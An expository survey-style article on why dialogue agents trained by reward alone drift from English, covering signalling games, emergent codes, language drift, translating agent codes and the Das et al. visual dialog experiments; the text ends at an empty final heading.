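# Pretraining dialogue agents on human language before reinforcement learning

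## Why reward alone does not lead agents to English

Dialogue agents are programs that exchange messages with a person or another program to complete a task. One way to build them is to pretrain them on human language before reinforcement learning. An agent first learns to predict what people said in recorded conversations. It then practises the task, and training makes the messages that led to success more likely. In *Learning Cooperative Visual Dialog Agents with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Das, Kottur and colleagues (2017) applied this method to two agents that talk about a picture, to keep the agents from inventing a language that people could not interpret.

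Without pretraining on human language, a pair of agents would invent their own language, because the reward measures only whether they succeed at the task. Suppose one agent, the speaker, is given information that the other, the listener, needs, such as which of several objects is the target. The speaker can send only discrete symbols, which are items from a fixed list of, for example, letters, numbers or words. The listener then acts, and both agents receive the same reward, a number that is high if the action was right. The list may consist of English words, but a network that has never processed human text has no information about their meanings, so it treats "dog" only as, say, entry 412 on the list.

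### How the agents learn

Each agent has a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to its possible messages or actions. Here the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers inside it that affect its output.

Supervised learning adjusts the weights to fit examples. Suppose a person looked at a picture $u$ and wrote the caption $c$. Training then lowers the quantity

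$$-\sum_i \log p(c_i \mid c_{<i}, u),$$

which is small when the network gives a high probability to each word $c_i$ that the person wrote, given the picture and the words before it. Reinforcement learning (RL) has no examples to fit. The agent tries a message $m$ of its own, the task returns a reward $r$, and training lowers

$$-r\sum_i \log p(m_i \mid m_{<i}, u),$$

so that a message with a positive reward becomes more probable and a message with a negative reward less so. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, train speakers with both formulas. The first formula has a person's words in it. The only words in the second are the agent's own.

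A human listener could still push agents toward English, because confusing the listener would lower the reward. But collecting human responses throughout training is slow and expensive, so researchers mostly use self-play, in which agents train with each other or with copies of themselves, without a human who might misunderstand them.

### The Lewis signalling game

The philosopher David Lewis described the simplest version of this situation in 1969. As Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011) set it out in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, the sender observes a state of the world and picks a signal. The receiver, who observes the signal but not the state, picks an act. Both then receive a payoff that depends on the state and the act. In the usual version, each state has exactly one right act, which earns both players 1, and every other act earns them 0. *Emergent Communication* (2022) lists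 the game, with deep networks as sender and receiver, among the most common test beds for languages that agents invent.

Write $\sigma(m \mid s)$ for the probability that the speaker sends message $m$ in state $s$, and $\rho(a_s \mid m)$ for the probability that the listener answers $m$ with the act that is right in $s$. With $N$ equally likely states, the expected reward is

$$J = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s}\sum_{m}\sigma(m \mid s)\,\rho(a_s \mid m).$$

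*Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (Freeborn, 2025) defines the payoff as a function of states and acts alone. Messages enter the formula only as something to sum over, so any renaming of them, if made in both policies, reorders the terms without changing the total.

For example, suppose the objects are an apple, a ball and a cup, and the available words are "apple", "ball" and "cup". The speaker can choose from three words for the first object, two for the second and one for the last, which gives 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 one-to-one codes.

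| Word for the apple | Word for the ball | Word for the cup | Average reward with the trained partner | Average reward with an English-speaking listener |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "apple" | "ball" | "cup" | 1 | 1 |
| "apple" | "cup" | "ball" | 1 | 1/3 |
| "cup" | "ball" | "apple" | 1 | 1/3 |
| "ball" | "apple" | "cup" | 1 | 1/3 |
| "ball" | "cup" | "apple" | 1 | 0 |
| "cup" | "apple" | "ball" | 1 | 0 |

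Training uses only the fourth column, which has the same value in every row. A user would care about the last column, which averages 1/3, exactly what the English speaker would get by guessing.

The number of one-to-one codes grows as the factorial of the number of objects. With ten objects and ten words, there are 10! = 3,628,800 codes, and only one of them is English. *On the Interaction Between Supervision and Self-Play in Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) uses a game of this size as its simplest case. The larger version has objects with six properties, ten possible values per property and a vocabulary of 60 words. There are about 8 × 10<sup>81</sup> ways to match the 60 words one-to-one with the 60 values, not counting codes that don't build their messages word by word.

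### How chance picks a code

Hu and colleagues study how a pair settles on a code under a very simple learning rule, in which the probability of a choice is proportional to the reward it has earned so far. They describe the rule with urns. The speaker has one urn for each object, and each urn starts with one ball for each word. The listener has one urn for each word, and each starts with one ball for each object. Both draw at random. If the round succeeds, each puts the drawn ball back and adds another of the same kind.

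Suppose the first target is the apple, the speaker draws "cup", and the listener draws the apple. The chance of this was 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. Afterwards, two of the four balls in the speaker's apple urn read "cup", and two of the four balls in the listener's "cup" urn stand for the apple. The next time the apple is the target, the chance that they succeed using "cup" is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The chance that they succeed using "apple", the English word, has fallen from 1/9 to 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12. One lucky round has given a wrong word a threefold advantage, and later successes tend to widen it. Freeborn describes this as breaking a symmetry between signals that were arbitrary at the start.

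Hu and colleagues prove that every one-to-one code is a possible end point of this process, each with a probability above zero. Because the urns start out equal, no code has a head start, so all six codes in the example have the same probability and English can have at most one chance in six. In the game with ten objects it has at most one in 3,628,800. (I say "at most" because some runs end in a worse code.) 

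Two agents may end up using one word for two objects and two other words for the third, which earns them only two thirds of the full reward. Skyrms (2008), in *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers*, calls this outcome partial pooling. It can persist even though both agents would do better with a one-to-one code.

Deep networks use a large number of weights instead of urns. The weights start at random values unless the designer copies them from an earlier model, and random weights are no more likely to link the word "apple" to apples than to cups. Learning then proceeds much as it does with urns. The starting weights make some pairings slightly more likely than others, early successes strengthen a few of those pairings, and the rest of the code develops around them.

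### The babbling equilibrium

A pair of agents may also fail to develop any code. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) defines a babbling equilibrium as one in which the sender's signals do not depend on what the sender knows and the receiver's acts do not depend on the signals.

In the three-object game, suppose the speaker utters random words and the listener always picks the apple. They succeed a third of the time. If only the speaker switches to perfect English, the reward stays at 1/3 because the listener still picks the apple. If only the listener starts to interpret the words as English, it also stays at 1/3 because the words are still random. The reward rises only if both agents change, so neither agent's own reward signal moves it towards English.

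The risk that agents get stuck babbling depends on the game. Skyrms studies it with the replicator dynamics, a standard model in which strategies spread in proportion to how well they do. The model is also a limiting case of reinforcement learning. With two equally likely states, almost every starting point leads to full communication. When one state is much more common than the other, some starting points lead to no communication, because a listener who always guesses the common state already does well. For neural agents, Lowe and colleagues point to two conditions that make the problem worse: random starting weights, which make repeated coordination unlikely, and infrequent rewards. Even if reward alone gets a pair past babbling, chance still determines which code they settle on.

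### Why a code can move, and who loses by it

If the pair starts with English, reward keeps it there in the three-word game. If the speaker alone swaps "apple" and "ball", the average reward drops from 1 to 1/3. The reward returns to 1 if the listener makes the same swap, but if the two swap gradually, it falls before it recovers. Skyrms calls one-to-one codes strict equilibria because any change by one side alone lowers the reward.

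Natural language has far more possible messages than the task needs. If the vocabulary includes a fourth word, "dax", that the speaker never uses, the listener's response to it has no effect on the reward and can change freely as training alters the weights. If the listener comes to pick the apple when it receives "dax", the speaker can say "apple" or "dax" with equal success. If the speaker then stops saying "apple", the listener's response to that word can change too. The pair has then stopped using the English word for an apple, while the reward has stayed at its maximum throughout. The speakers that Lazaridou and colleagues pretrain on captions have a vocabulary of 2,685 words and can use up to 25 words per message, but their task is only to identify one of two pictures. A single yes or no would be enough for that, so the reward leaves nearly everything else in the message unconstrained.

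Co-adaptation of this kind does no harm within the pair, but it shuts out anyone who has not gone through the same changes. Cope and Schoots (2021), in *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods*, explain that agents that train together usually learn one particular code rather than how to work out a code with somebody new. Strangers then succeed only if they happen to have learned the same code. Lazaridou and colleagues measured the effect with people. On the harder set of picture pairs, a speaker trained on reward alone, with no human language, reached 98% success with the listener it had trained with. Human listeners reached 50%, which is chance level for two pictures.

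### Three kinds of language drift

Language drift occurs when a pretrained agent's messages move away from human language during later training. Lazaridou and colleagues divide it into structural, semantic and pragmatic drift. A target picture of a red kite over a beach can illustrate the difference.

Structural drift is the loss of grammatical form. For example, the speaker produces "kite kite red beach beach", and the listener still picks the right picture. Anyone who reads the transcript will notice the drift, and a program can also detect it. Lazaridou and colleagues score each message by the probability that a language model trained on ordinary text gives it.

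Semantic drift occurs when words lose their ordinary meanings. For example, a speaker shown a red kite says "A green kite flies over the beach" because the speaker and listener have come to use "green" to mean red. The sentence is good English, so a reader has to see the picture to catch the error. The score for semantic drift comes from a language model that takes both the picture and the text as input.

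Pragmatic drift occurs when agents stop using and interpreting words in context as people would. Suppose both pictures now show a red kite over a beach, one at noon and one at dusk, and the dusk picture is the target. The speaker says "A red kite flies over the beach". The sentence is grammatical and true, but it doesn't help a person choose between the pictures. A human speaker would have mentioned the dusk. The trained listener still picks the right picture because the two agents have come to associate the sentence with the darker image.

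Something close to this happened in the experiments of Lazaridou and colleagues, even when the speaker could only choose among captions that people had written. In one round it chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures. A person could only have guessed which picture was meant, but the trained listener chose correctly, so the private meaning helped the agents succeed where the ordinary meaning would have left the result to chance. Lazaridou and colleagues consider pragmatic drift the most severe of the three kinds of drift. It is also the hardest to detect, since it is not visible in the transcript or the picture. They measure it indirectly, by the gap between the trained listener's success and a human listener's. Garbled grammar and altered word meanings widen the same gap, so it indicates pragmatic drift only when the sentences are otherwise sound.

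Lowe and colleagues describe the language a designer wants as one that satisfies two constraints. It must earn a high reward in the task and agree with a sample of what people say. Self-play enforces only the first constraint, and researchers differ over when to introduce the second. Some let the agents invent a language and then connect it to a human one. Others teach the agents a human language before training them on reward, and others hold them to that language throughout reward training.

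## The view that agents should invent their own language

Some researchers would rather let agents invent a language than train them on recorded conversations. Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, accept that a network can learn from recordings which words tend to follow which. But a recording continues the same way whatever the network produces, so the network learns nothing about how its words affect a listener. People use words to coordinate with others and to make things happen. On this view, which draws on the philosophers Ludwig Wittgenstein and J. L. Austin, words get their meaning from that use, and an agent has to learn them by using them with a partner.

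Mordatch and Abbeel (2017), in *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*, add that success is easier to measure than imitation. They count an agent as understanding a language if it can use the language to reach its goals, which a program can check exactly. Whether an agent sounds like a person is less clearly defined, and people have to judge it.

Agents that invent their own language also don't need human conversations to train on. Two agents can play as many games together as computing time allows, and people can join as players later. The language they develop can fit the task closely, with words only for what the partner needs to know.

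### Two early experiments

In Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni's game, two networks see a pair of photographs showing two of 463 kinds of object, such as cats, apples and cars. Only one network, the sender, knows which photograph is the target. It sends one symbol from a list of 10 or 100 to the other network, the receiver, which picks a photograph. Both get a reward of 1 if the choice is right and 0 if it is wrong. After 50,000 training games, every version of the two networks succeeded in at least 99% of test games.

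To find out what the symbols meant, the researchers grouped the objects by the symbol that the sender used most often for each. They then compared the groups with 20 ordinary categories, such as weapons and mammals, by measuring purity, the share of objects that belong to the most common category in their group. The symbols loosely matched the human categories. The best sender used 58 of its 100 symbols and reached a purity of 46%, against 19% for a random assignment of symbols.

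Another design of sender used only two symbols and still won 99% of its games. The symbols corresponded roughly to living and non-living things, but that distinction alone would have left the receiver guessing whenever both photographs showed living things or both showed non-living ones, as many pairs must have. The sender could see both photographs, so its symbol probably also conveyed some comparison between them. A person who joined the game thinking that a symbol simply meant "living" would have been misled.

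The experiment also relied partly on human data. Both agents received the photographs through a vision network already trained to classify images using labels from people. The agents had to invent words, but they started with a good deal of information about which things look alike.

Mordatch and Abbeel gave their agents more to talk about. Coloured agents move around a flat simulated world that contains coloured landmarks. Each agent has a private goal, which may involve another agent. For example, the red agent's goal might be for the blue agent to go to the green landmark. At each moment an agent can utter one of 20 symbols or stay silent. The symbols have no meaning at the start, and all agents share one reward.

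The agents developed separate symbols for actions, landmark colours and, in larger groups, other agents. A typical message was GOTO followed by GREEN, although the researchers added the English labels. Such a code is compositional, which means each part of a message contributes its own part of the meaning. The average reward in testing was −0.392 with communication and −0.920 without it.

The agents' code did fit the task. The action symbol usually came first because the listener could act on it immediately, moving towards the middle of all the landmarks and changing course when it received the colour. When there was only one landmark, the agents developed no symbol for landmarks. When the researchers disabled the symbols but let agents see one another's gaze, the agents pointed by looking. Without symbols or gaze, they led their partners to the landmark, and they pushed partners that could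 see nothing.

Reward for the task was not enough to produce this structure, however. Mordatch and Abbeel added a second reward for using common symbols. If the agents have uttered $n$ symbols so far, $n_k$ of them the symbol $c_k$, then another use of $c_k$ adds

$$\log \frac{n_k}{\alpha + n - 1},$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant that the designers choose. Ignoring the small effect of $\alpha$, a symbol that makes up half of all utterances costs 0.7 each time, and one that makes up a hundredth costs 4.6. Two symbols with the same meaning therefore tend to merge. Simply shortening the list did not work, because training got stuck on codes that used one symbol for several concepts. The researchers also rewarded agents for predicting one another's goals, which favoured clear messages.

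### A code for 64 objects

Das and colleagues tested whether agents could invent a language from scratch before they trained agents on photographs. Their synthetic world contains 64 objects, one for each combination of four shapes, four colours and four styles, such as filled or dashed. In each of six tasks, an answerer receives a description of one object, and a questioner has to find out two of the object's attributes in a given order, such as colour and then shape.

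The dialogue has two rounds. In each, the questioner sends X, Y or Z and the answerer replies with 1, 2, 3 or 4. The questioner then guesses a pair of attribute values, and both agents receive +1 if the pair is right and −1 if it is wrong.

The world is small enough that each agent can use a table instead of a neural network. The table lists, for every situation, an estimate of the reward that will follow each possible action. Das and colleagues train the agents with tabular Q-learning. One agent updates its estimates over 10,000 dialogues to match the rewards that followed its actions, while the other's table stays fixed, and then they switch. During training, an agent takes the action with the highest estimate 60% of the time and tries the others at random the rest of the time, so that it can discover better ones.

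The pair quickly learned to play perfectly. The questioner used X to ask about colour, Y about shape and Z about style. After X, the answer 1 meant purple, 2 green, 3 blue and 4 red. The same four symbols stood for shapes after Y and for styles after Z. If the object is a filled purple square and the task is colour and then shape, the questioner sends X and gets 1, then sends Y and gets the symbol for a square.

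Two restrictions helped produce this code. One was that the answerer had only four possible answers. Two answers can form only 4 × 4 = 16 sequences, too few to identify one of 64 objects, so the answerer could describe only part of the object, and the questions determined which part. In pilot runs with 64 or more answer symbols, the answerer gave every object its own symbol and sent it whatever the question was. The questioner could then get any attribute it needed from that symbol, so its questions were unnecessary.

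Das and colleagues' other restriction was on the questioner's memory. They removed the task from its input just before the final guess, so its own questions were the only record of what it had to report. It had to ask X and then Y when the task was colour and shape, and Y and then X when the task was shape and colour.

### How much restriction a readable code needs

In the same year, four members of that team examined these restrictions more closely. *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) used the same 64 objects and six tasks, but with neural networks instead of tables and a questioner that remembered its task to the end. It also held out a fifth of the objects for testing. An agent with separate words for "red" and "square" can describe a red square that never appeared in training, but an agent that has only memorised a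 code for each object will fail on a new combination of attributes.

In every setting the agents got all the training objects right. Their codes differed widely.

| Question symbols | Answer symbols | Answerer's memory | Code that developed | Both attributes right on unseen objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Kept | Arbitrary pairs of symbols for each object | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | Kept | Pairs of answers with no separate meanings | 38.5% |
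| 3 | 4 | Erased after each round | One question symbol per attribute, one answer symbol per value | 74.4% |

With 64 answer symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and encoded the object in its answers over the two rounds. It could encode a filled red triangle as symbol 14 followed by 31, or as 40 followed by 1.

The setting with 12 answer symbols is the most instructive, because the agents did not develop anything like English even though the vocabulary seemed suited to it. There was exactly one question symbol for each of the three attributes and one answer symbol for each of the 12 attribute values. But the questioner used its first symbol to name the whole task, with one symbol for "colour and shape" in either order, and its second symbol had no consistent use. The answerer then had 12 × 12 = 144 pairs of answers available for the 16 possible results, and it divided them up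 arbitrarily, so that the second answer meant nothing without the first.

Kottur and colleagues got a compositional code only when they limited the answerer to four possible answers and erased its memory between rounds. Without memory, the answerer cannot tell the first round from the second, so it gives the same answer to a question in both. Two answers can distinguish exactly 16 cases, the number of possible results for a task, so neither answer can carry information the task does not need. Suppose the questioner sends X both when it needs colour and shape and when it needs colour and style. The answer to X can then depend only on colour, because any dependence on shape would waste capacity in the second task.

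The scores on unseen objects come from a small test. They match 20, 30 and 58 correct answers out of 78, the total that 13 objects with six tasks each would give. The jump to 74.4% is too large to be due to chance on a few objects, but the gap between the first two settings is only ten answers.

These results weaken the case for invention in two ways. First, a code that earns full reward may have no words in any ordinary sense. Second, the successful restrictions depended on the designers' knowledge of the world, since they chose three questions and four answers to match objects they had built from three attributes with four values each. Nobody has such a list of attributes and values for photographs. Das and colleagues concluded that inventing a readable language for real images would be extremely difficult and needlessly reinvent English, and they used pretraining for that part of their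 work.

Even the best of these codes is not English, so a person who wants to ask about colour has to be told to say "X".

### Connecting an invented code to English

Defenders of invented languages can reply that agents may use any code, as long as people can connect it to English. In both early experiments, the researchers wanted such a connection. Mordatch and Abbeel planned to expose later agents to human language, and Lazaridou and colleagues tried a simple way of doing so in 2016.

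Their sender spent half its training steps on the game and the other half learning the usual names of photographed objects, using the same 100 symbols as names. The agents still played perfectly, and purity rose to 70%. When the target was an object whose name the sender had studied, it used that name 47% of the time, compared with 1% expected by chance.

The researchers then trained a pair of agents on other pictures, few of which showed anything the sender had learned to name, and asked people to play the receiver. These people picked the right picture 68% of the time, against 50% for guessing. All ten people understood "dolphin" as a stretch of sea. This is a real gain in readability, but it came from human labels used during training, so the method still needed human data.

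Agents' invented language can be translated into human language without changing how the agents are trained. *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) studies agents that exchange lists of numbers instead of symbols, a code called neuralese. Ordinary machine translation learns from texts that exist in both languages, but there are no such texts for neuralese. Pairing a message with whatever a person said in the same situation is also unreliable, because the person may have been pointing out something different.

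Andreas and colleagues instead compare what a listener could infer. Let $\beta_z(x)$ be the probability that the speaker is in situation $x$, given the message $z$ and what the listener can already see. The mismatch between an agent's message $z$ and a human phrase $z'$ is the average, over the contexts in which speakers might use them, of

$$\sum_x \beta_z(x)\log\frac{\beta_z(x)}{\beta_{z'}(x)}.$$

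The mismatch is zero when the two messages support the same beliefs, and the translator picks the phrase with the smallest mismatch. For example, suppose the target is either a red or a blue square, and an agent's message makes the red square 90% likely. If the word "red" makes the red square 88% likely and "warm" makes it 60% likely, the mismatches are 0.002 and 0.23, so the translator picks "red".

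Andreas and colleagues prove that if a translation has an average mismatch of at most $D$, a listener who acts sensibly on those beliefs loses at most $\sqrt{2D}$ in reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the example, this limit is about 0.06 for "red" and 0.67 for "warm". Once $D$ reaches 0.5, the limit covers the whole reward scale and so guarantees nothing.

The method did well at naming colours. A simulated human listener scored slightly higher with translated messages than with people's own colour words, which suggests the agents had found a better way to tell the colours apart.

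Translation did much worse in a driving game in which two cars that cannot see each other have to avoid a collision. Given a message and two possible situations, the listener had to say which situation the message came from. The agents were right 85% of the time with each other's messages, and the simulated human was right 77% of the time with human messages. With translated agent messages, the simulated human was right 57% of the time, only a little better than guessing.

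Translation can lose meaning because the translator chooses from a fixed list of phrases that people have used, and a concept without a phrase gets the nearest one available. The translator also estimates the meaning of a message without the speaker's memory of earlier messages, so it would probably translate imprecisely a code like the one Kottur and colleagues found with 12 answer symbols, where the second answer depends on the first.

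Even the most accurate translation on the list can be the wrong one for the task. Andreas and colleagues imagine one language with a name for every shape and another with only "few" and "many", for the number of sides. A listener has to pull one lever for large shapes and another for small ones. The hexagon is large, but "many" also describes a small shape. So although "many" is the more accurate translation of "hexagon", only "few" is sure to make the listener pull the correct lever. Andreas and colleagues choose accuracy because they want people to form true beliefs about what the agents are doing.

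Their translator also needs examples of human language for each task. For the driving game, they recorded nearly 400 games between people, with more than 2,000 messages. Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025) show in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* that methods developed for human languages can translate agents' codes without matched pairs of messages. Translation works better when the agents' task covers a wide variety of meanings, and the codes are harder to interpret when the task requires fine distinctions among similar things. Those who favour invented languages expect agents to develop specialised codes, but the codes that fit their tasks best may be the hardest for people to read.

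### Invention since 2025

Researchers still study languages that agents build from scratch, though often for reasons other than making agents that can talk to people. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, gave two motives for the field: to learn how human language might have evolved, and to make machines that communicate more flexibly. *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* (2025) adds a third, to produce invented text that can help train models for human languages, and pretraining the agents on human text would defeat that purpose.

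Other projects need agents without human language because they study what communication alone can produce. *Math Takes Two* (2026) tests whether agents with a strictly limited vocabulary can develop symbols for quantities and extend them to quantities they have not encountered. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) examines whether agents trained only by reward develop a signal that refers to themselves. Such a signal would mean little in an agent that had learned the word "I" from people. *The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon* (2026) treats the efficiency and obscurity of invented codes as evidence about whether thought needs a language-like form. It doesn't matter for these purposes that the agents don't develop English.

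A second group of experiments uses large language models as the players. These models have already learned human language, so the experiments test how they adapt it or take up a new one. In *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025), 45 people first learned a made-up language with words such as "watopo" and "pikuku", which had no internal structure. Thirty then played a referential game in pairs, and 15 played with a language model. *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that these pairs and pairs of models developed usable vocabularies, and that the human-model pairs developed conventions closer to human ones. It also examines how hard outsiders find it to interpret the efficient codes that models produce when prompted to.

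Some of this work doesn't train the players. *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (2026) changes only the models' instructions. In *GlossoGen* (2026), groups of language models had to share information to succeed, and their language changed only when they were under pressure to communicate more effectively.

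## The view that human dialogue comes first and reward second

Das and colleagues' two agents first learn to imitate recorded human conversations about photographs and only then play a guessing game for reward. The order comes from AlphaGo, the Go program that learned from the games of human experts before it improved through self-play. The analogy is imperfect because a sentence that no human would say is a failure even if it wins the game, whereas a winning move that no human would make is welcome in Go. The human data therefore have to keep the agents speaking English as well as give them a good start.

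Pretraining matters more with photographs than with 64 synthetic objects, because agents without it would hardly ever earn an informative reward. In *Community Regularization of Visually-Grounded Dialog*, Agarwal, Gurumurthy and colleagues (2018) rebuilt the game with their own networks. Their questioner chooses from 8,645 words for each of up to 16 positions, which allows about 10<sup>63</sup> different 16-word questions. A network with random weights would almost never produce a sensible question, and an untrained partner couldn't answer it anyway. One reason for pretraining, according to an early version of the paper by Das and colleagues, is that most exchanges would otherwise add no information about the picture.

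Das and colleagues also had a reason to train beyond imitation. During supervised training, the network receives a human conversation up to some point and produces the next answer. Training compares that answer with the person's and discards it, and the next round starts from the human transcript, so the network never has to continue from its own mistakes. In use, its own words make up the history, and one odd answer can lead to another. Self-play puts the agents in that situation during training.

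### The recorded conversations

The human data come from VisDial, a collection of conversations about everyday photographs. For *Visual Dialog* (2016), Das, Kottur and colleagues paired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. One worker, who could read a one-line caption but not see the picture, asked ten questions to imagine the scene better. The other saw both the picture and the caption and answered in free text.

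Hiding the picture from the questioners made the questions in VisDial more useful. People who can see a picture tend to ask about what's in it. In an older dataset collected that way, a program could score 87% on questions beginning "Do you see a" by always answering "yes". But people who can't see the picture also ask questions that can't be answered from it, so VisDial contains many answers such as "I can't tell" and "I can't see", and agents that imitate the data learn to give them.

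The reinforcement-learning experiment used an early release of VisDial with 68,000 pictures and 680,000 question-answer pairs.

### The guessing game and the two networks

In the game, the agents play the same roles as the workers. The questioner receives a caption, such as "Two zebra are walking around their pen at the zoo", and the answerer receives the picture as well. They exchange ten questions and answers in English. After each answer, the questioner guesses what the picture is like.

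The questioner's guess is a prediction of the hidden picture's features, a list of 4,096 numbers. A separate network called VGG-16, already trained to recognise objects in photographs, computes these features for any picture, and pictures with similar contents tend to have similar features. A program can then search a collection for the pictures whose features are closest to the guess. Nobody has to label the pictures, so any captioned picture can be used for a game.

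If the agents could send lists of numbers, the answerer would only have to send the features, and the questions would be pointless. Restricting the agents to words prevents this. It also lets people read the conversation and, after training, take over either role.

Both agents consist mainly of LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which process a sequence one item at a time while updating a running summary. The questioner works in four steps:

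1. One LSTM condenses the latest question and answer into 512 numbers.
2. A second LSTM combines these with the earlier rounds into a summary of the whole dialogue.
3. A single layer of weights, the image predictor, turns the summary into a guess at the picture's features.
4. A third LSTM uses the summary to produce the next question, word by word.

The answerer has a similar structure, but one of its LSTMs encodes the new question, its summary also includes the features of the actual picture, and it has no image predictor.

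### The reward

Let $y$ be the true features of the picture and $\hat y_t$ the questioner's guess after round $t$. With $\ell$ for the distance between two lists of features, both agents receive

$$r_t = \ell(\hat y_{t-1}, y) - \ell(\hat y_t, y).$$

The reward for each round is how much closer it brought the guess to the truth. Suppose the guess from the caption alone is 10.0 from the truth. After the first question and answer the distance is 8.5, and after the second it is 8.9. The reward is 10.0 − 8.5 = +1.5 for the first round and 8.5 − 8.9 = −0.4 for the second. The two rewards add up to 1.1, the improvement from 10.0 to 8.9, because the intermediate distance cancels out. In the experiments, the distance $\ell$ is the squared Euclidean distance, which is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists.

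Das and colleagues reward each round separately, because a single reward for the whole dialogue would not distinguish its good exchanges from its bad ones. But a question then gets no credit for leading to a better one two rounds later.

The agents learn from the rewards through REINFORCE, the standard algorithm behind the reward formula given earlier. If $s_t^Q$ is the caption and dialogue available to the questioner, $q_t$ its question and $\pi_Q$ its policy with weights $\theta_Q$, the weights move in the direction

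$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,r_t\,\nabla_{\theta_Q}\log \pi_Q(q_t \mid s_t^Q)\right].$$

The gradient $\nabla_{\theta_Q}\log \pi_Q$ is the change in the weights that most increases the probability of the question. Multiplying it by the reward sets the size and direction of the step. In the example, the step makes the first question more probable with a strength of 1.5 and the second less probable with a strength of 0.4. The same rule applies to the answerer's words. The image predictor needs no trial and error, because training can compare its guess directly with the true features.

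Under this rule, the reward does not depend on whether the agents use English. Suppose the first question was "Is it snowing?" and the answer was "No". If the agents had instead produced "snow snow any" and "tree no", and the guess had improved by the same amount, the reward would also have been 1.5, and training would have made those words more probable. Any English the agents keep must therefore come from their starting weights or from further training on human words.

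### From imitation to reward

Training has two stages. In the first, the agents do not interact, and each goes through the VisDial training conversations 15 times. The questioner learns to predict the next human question, the answerer learns to predict the human answer, and the image predictor learns to estimate the picture's features from the human dialogue.

The second stage introduces reward gradually. At first, the agents keep learning from human words in the first nine rounds of each dialogue and play only the tenth for reward. In the next epoch, they keep eight human rounds and play two, and so on until no human rounds are left. If the agents had to play all ten rounds immediately, one bad question might lead to a confused answer, and each further round might take them further from their training data. Playing only the last round at first limits this drift.

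Das and colleagues found both pretraining and this curriculum crucial to meaningful dialogue. But the curriculum protects the agents only until the number of human rounds reaches zero, after which they train with the reward rule alone.

### What the guessing scores measure

Das and colleagues tested the agents on about 9,500 pictures that neither agent had seen in reinforcement learning. After each round, they sorted the pictures by their distance from the questioner's guess and recorded the percentile rank of the right one. A percentile rank of 95% means the right picture was closer to the guess than 95% of the pictures were.

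After ten rounds, the agents trained with reward outperformed the pretrained agents by over 3%, or very roughly 300 places in the sorted list. All the agents improved during the first two or three rounds, but then every version except the fully trained one got worse, despite having more information. The published paper suggests that errors accumulate in the pretrained agents' dialogues, while agents trained with reward can avoid them. The early version of the paper proposed instead that it may be because helping a partner over many rounds encourages longer memory. The experiment doesn't establish which explanation is right.

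Das and colleagues also trained three versions in which one part kept its pretrained weights, either the questioner's language, the answerer's language or the image predictor. The fully trained agents beat all three. Part of the gain therefore came from the image predictor learning to interpret the dialogues that the agents actually produce, and the rest depended on the agents adapting to each other. This adaptation helps the team, but it is also how two agents move towards a private code.

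The questioner also has the caption, so a good guess doesn't necessarily mean the agents had a good conversation. Mironenco, Kianfar and colleagues (2017), in *Examining Cooperation in Visual Dialog Models*, rebuilt the pretrained agents and replaced one source of information at a time with random words or numbers. They tested the agents on 40,000 pictures.

| What the researchers randomised in every round | Percentile rank after round 10 |
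|---|---|
| Nothing | 92.6% |
| The picture's features | 92.2% |
| The answers | 91.7% |
| The questions | 89.6% |
| The caption | 52.5% |

The questioner did hardly better than chance (50%) without a meaningful caption, but lost less than one point without meaningful answers. Swapping "yes" and "no" in the answers changed its score by under 0.3 points. In one example, a picture of a stop sign, the ranking barely moved even though the researchers supplied false answers throughout.

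Mironenco and colleagues did not test agents trained with reward, which may make more use of the answers. The gain of 3% is about as large as the contribution they found from the questions in the pretrained pair, so it may be a substantial improvement in the use of dialogue despite being small in the total score. Their results also suggest that reward does little to encourage truthful answers at the start of fine-tuning, since a false "yes" hardly changes the reward if it hardly changes the guess.

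### How fine-tuning changed the conversations

Sample dialogues from Das and colleagues further illustrate the change. For a picture of two people on skis, the pretrained questioner asked in five of its ten rounds whether the people were wearing goggles. The answerer said it couldn't tell whether they were male or female, what they were wearing or what colour the skis were. After fine-tuning, the answerer said the people were wearing snow pants and jackets and there were many trees in the background.

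Das and colleagues attribute the evasions to imitation. People give many different answers to the same kind of question, and a network trained to predict them has to spread its probability over all of them. A noncommittal answer is safe because it fits so many pictures. But it doesn't improve the questioner's guess, so reward pushes the answerer to be specific.

Fine-tuning also changed which questions the questioner asked, though each was still in ordinary English. The pretrained questioner imitated human questions, while the fine-tuned one moved towards questions that its partner was better at answering. In the samples, many of these are about the general scene, such as whether there are trees, buildings or other people, whether it is day or night, and whether it is sunny. People ask such questions too, but usually after asking about the things in the caption.

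This makes the agents a better team, but it may not make either one a better partner for a person. One intended use is describing surroundings to people with impaired vision. An answerer whose usual partner has learned to ask about the weather would not help someone who wants to know what a sign says.

More specific answers can also be wrong. A person looking at the picture of a skateboarder said that the skateboarder wore no helmet and that nobody else was visible, but the fine-tuned answerer said that he was wearing a helmet and that there were two other people in the background. The pretrained answerer also made such errors. It said five times that the man's shoes were black, although the person couldn't see his shoes. For a picture of a cracker with cheese and greens, the fine-tuned questioner asked what kind of donut it was, and the answerer replied that it was plain with sugar on it.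 As with semantic drift, a reader could catch these mistakes only by checking the picture or the caption.

### Repetition and a remedy

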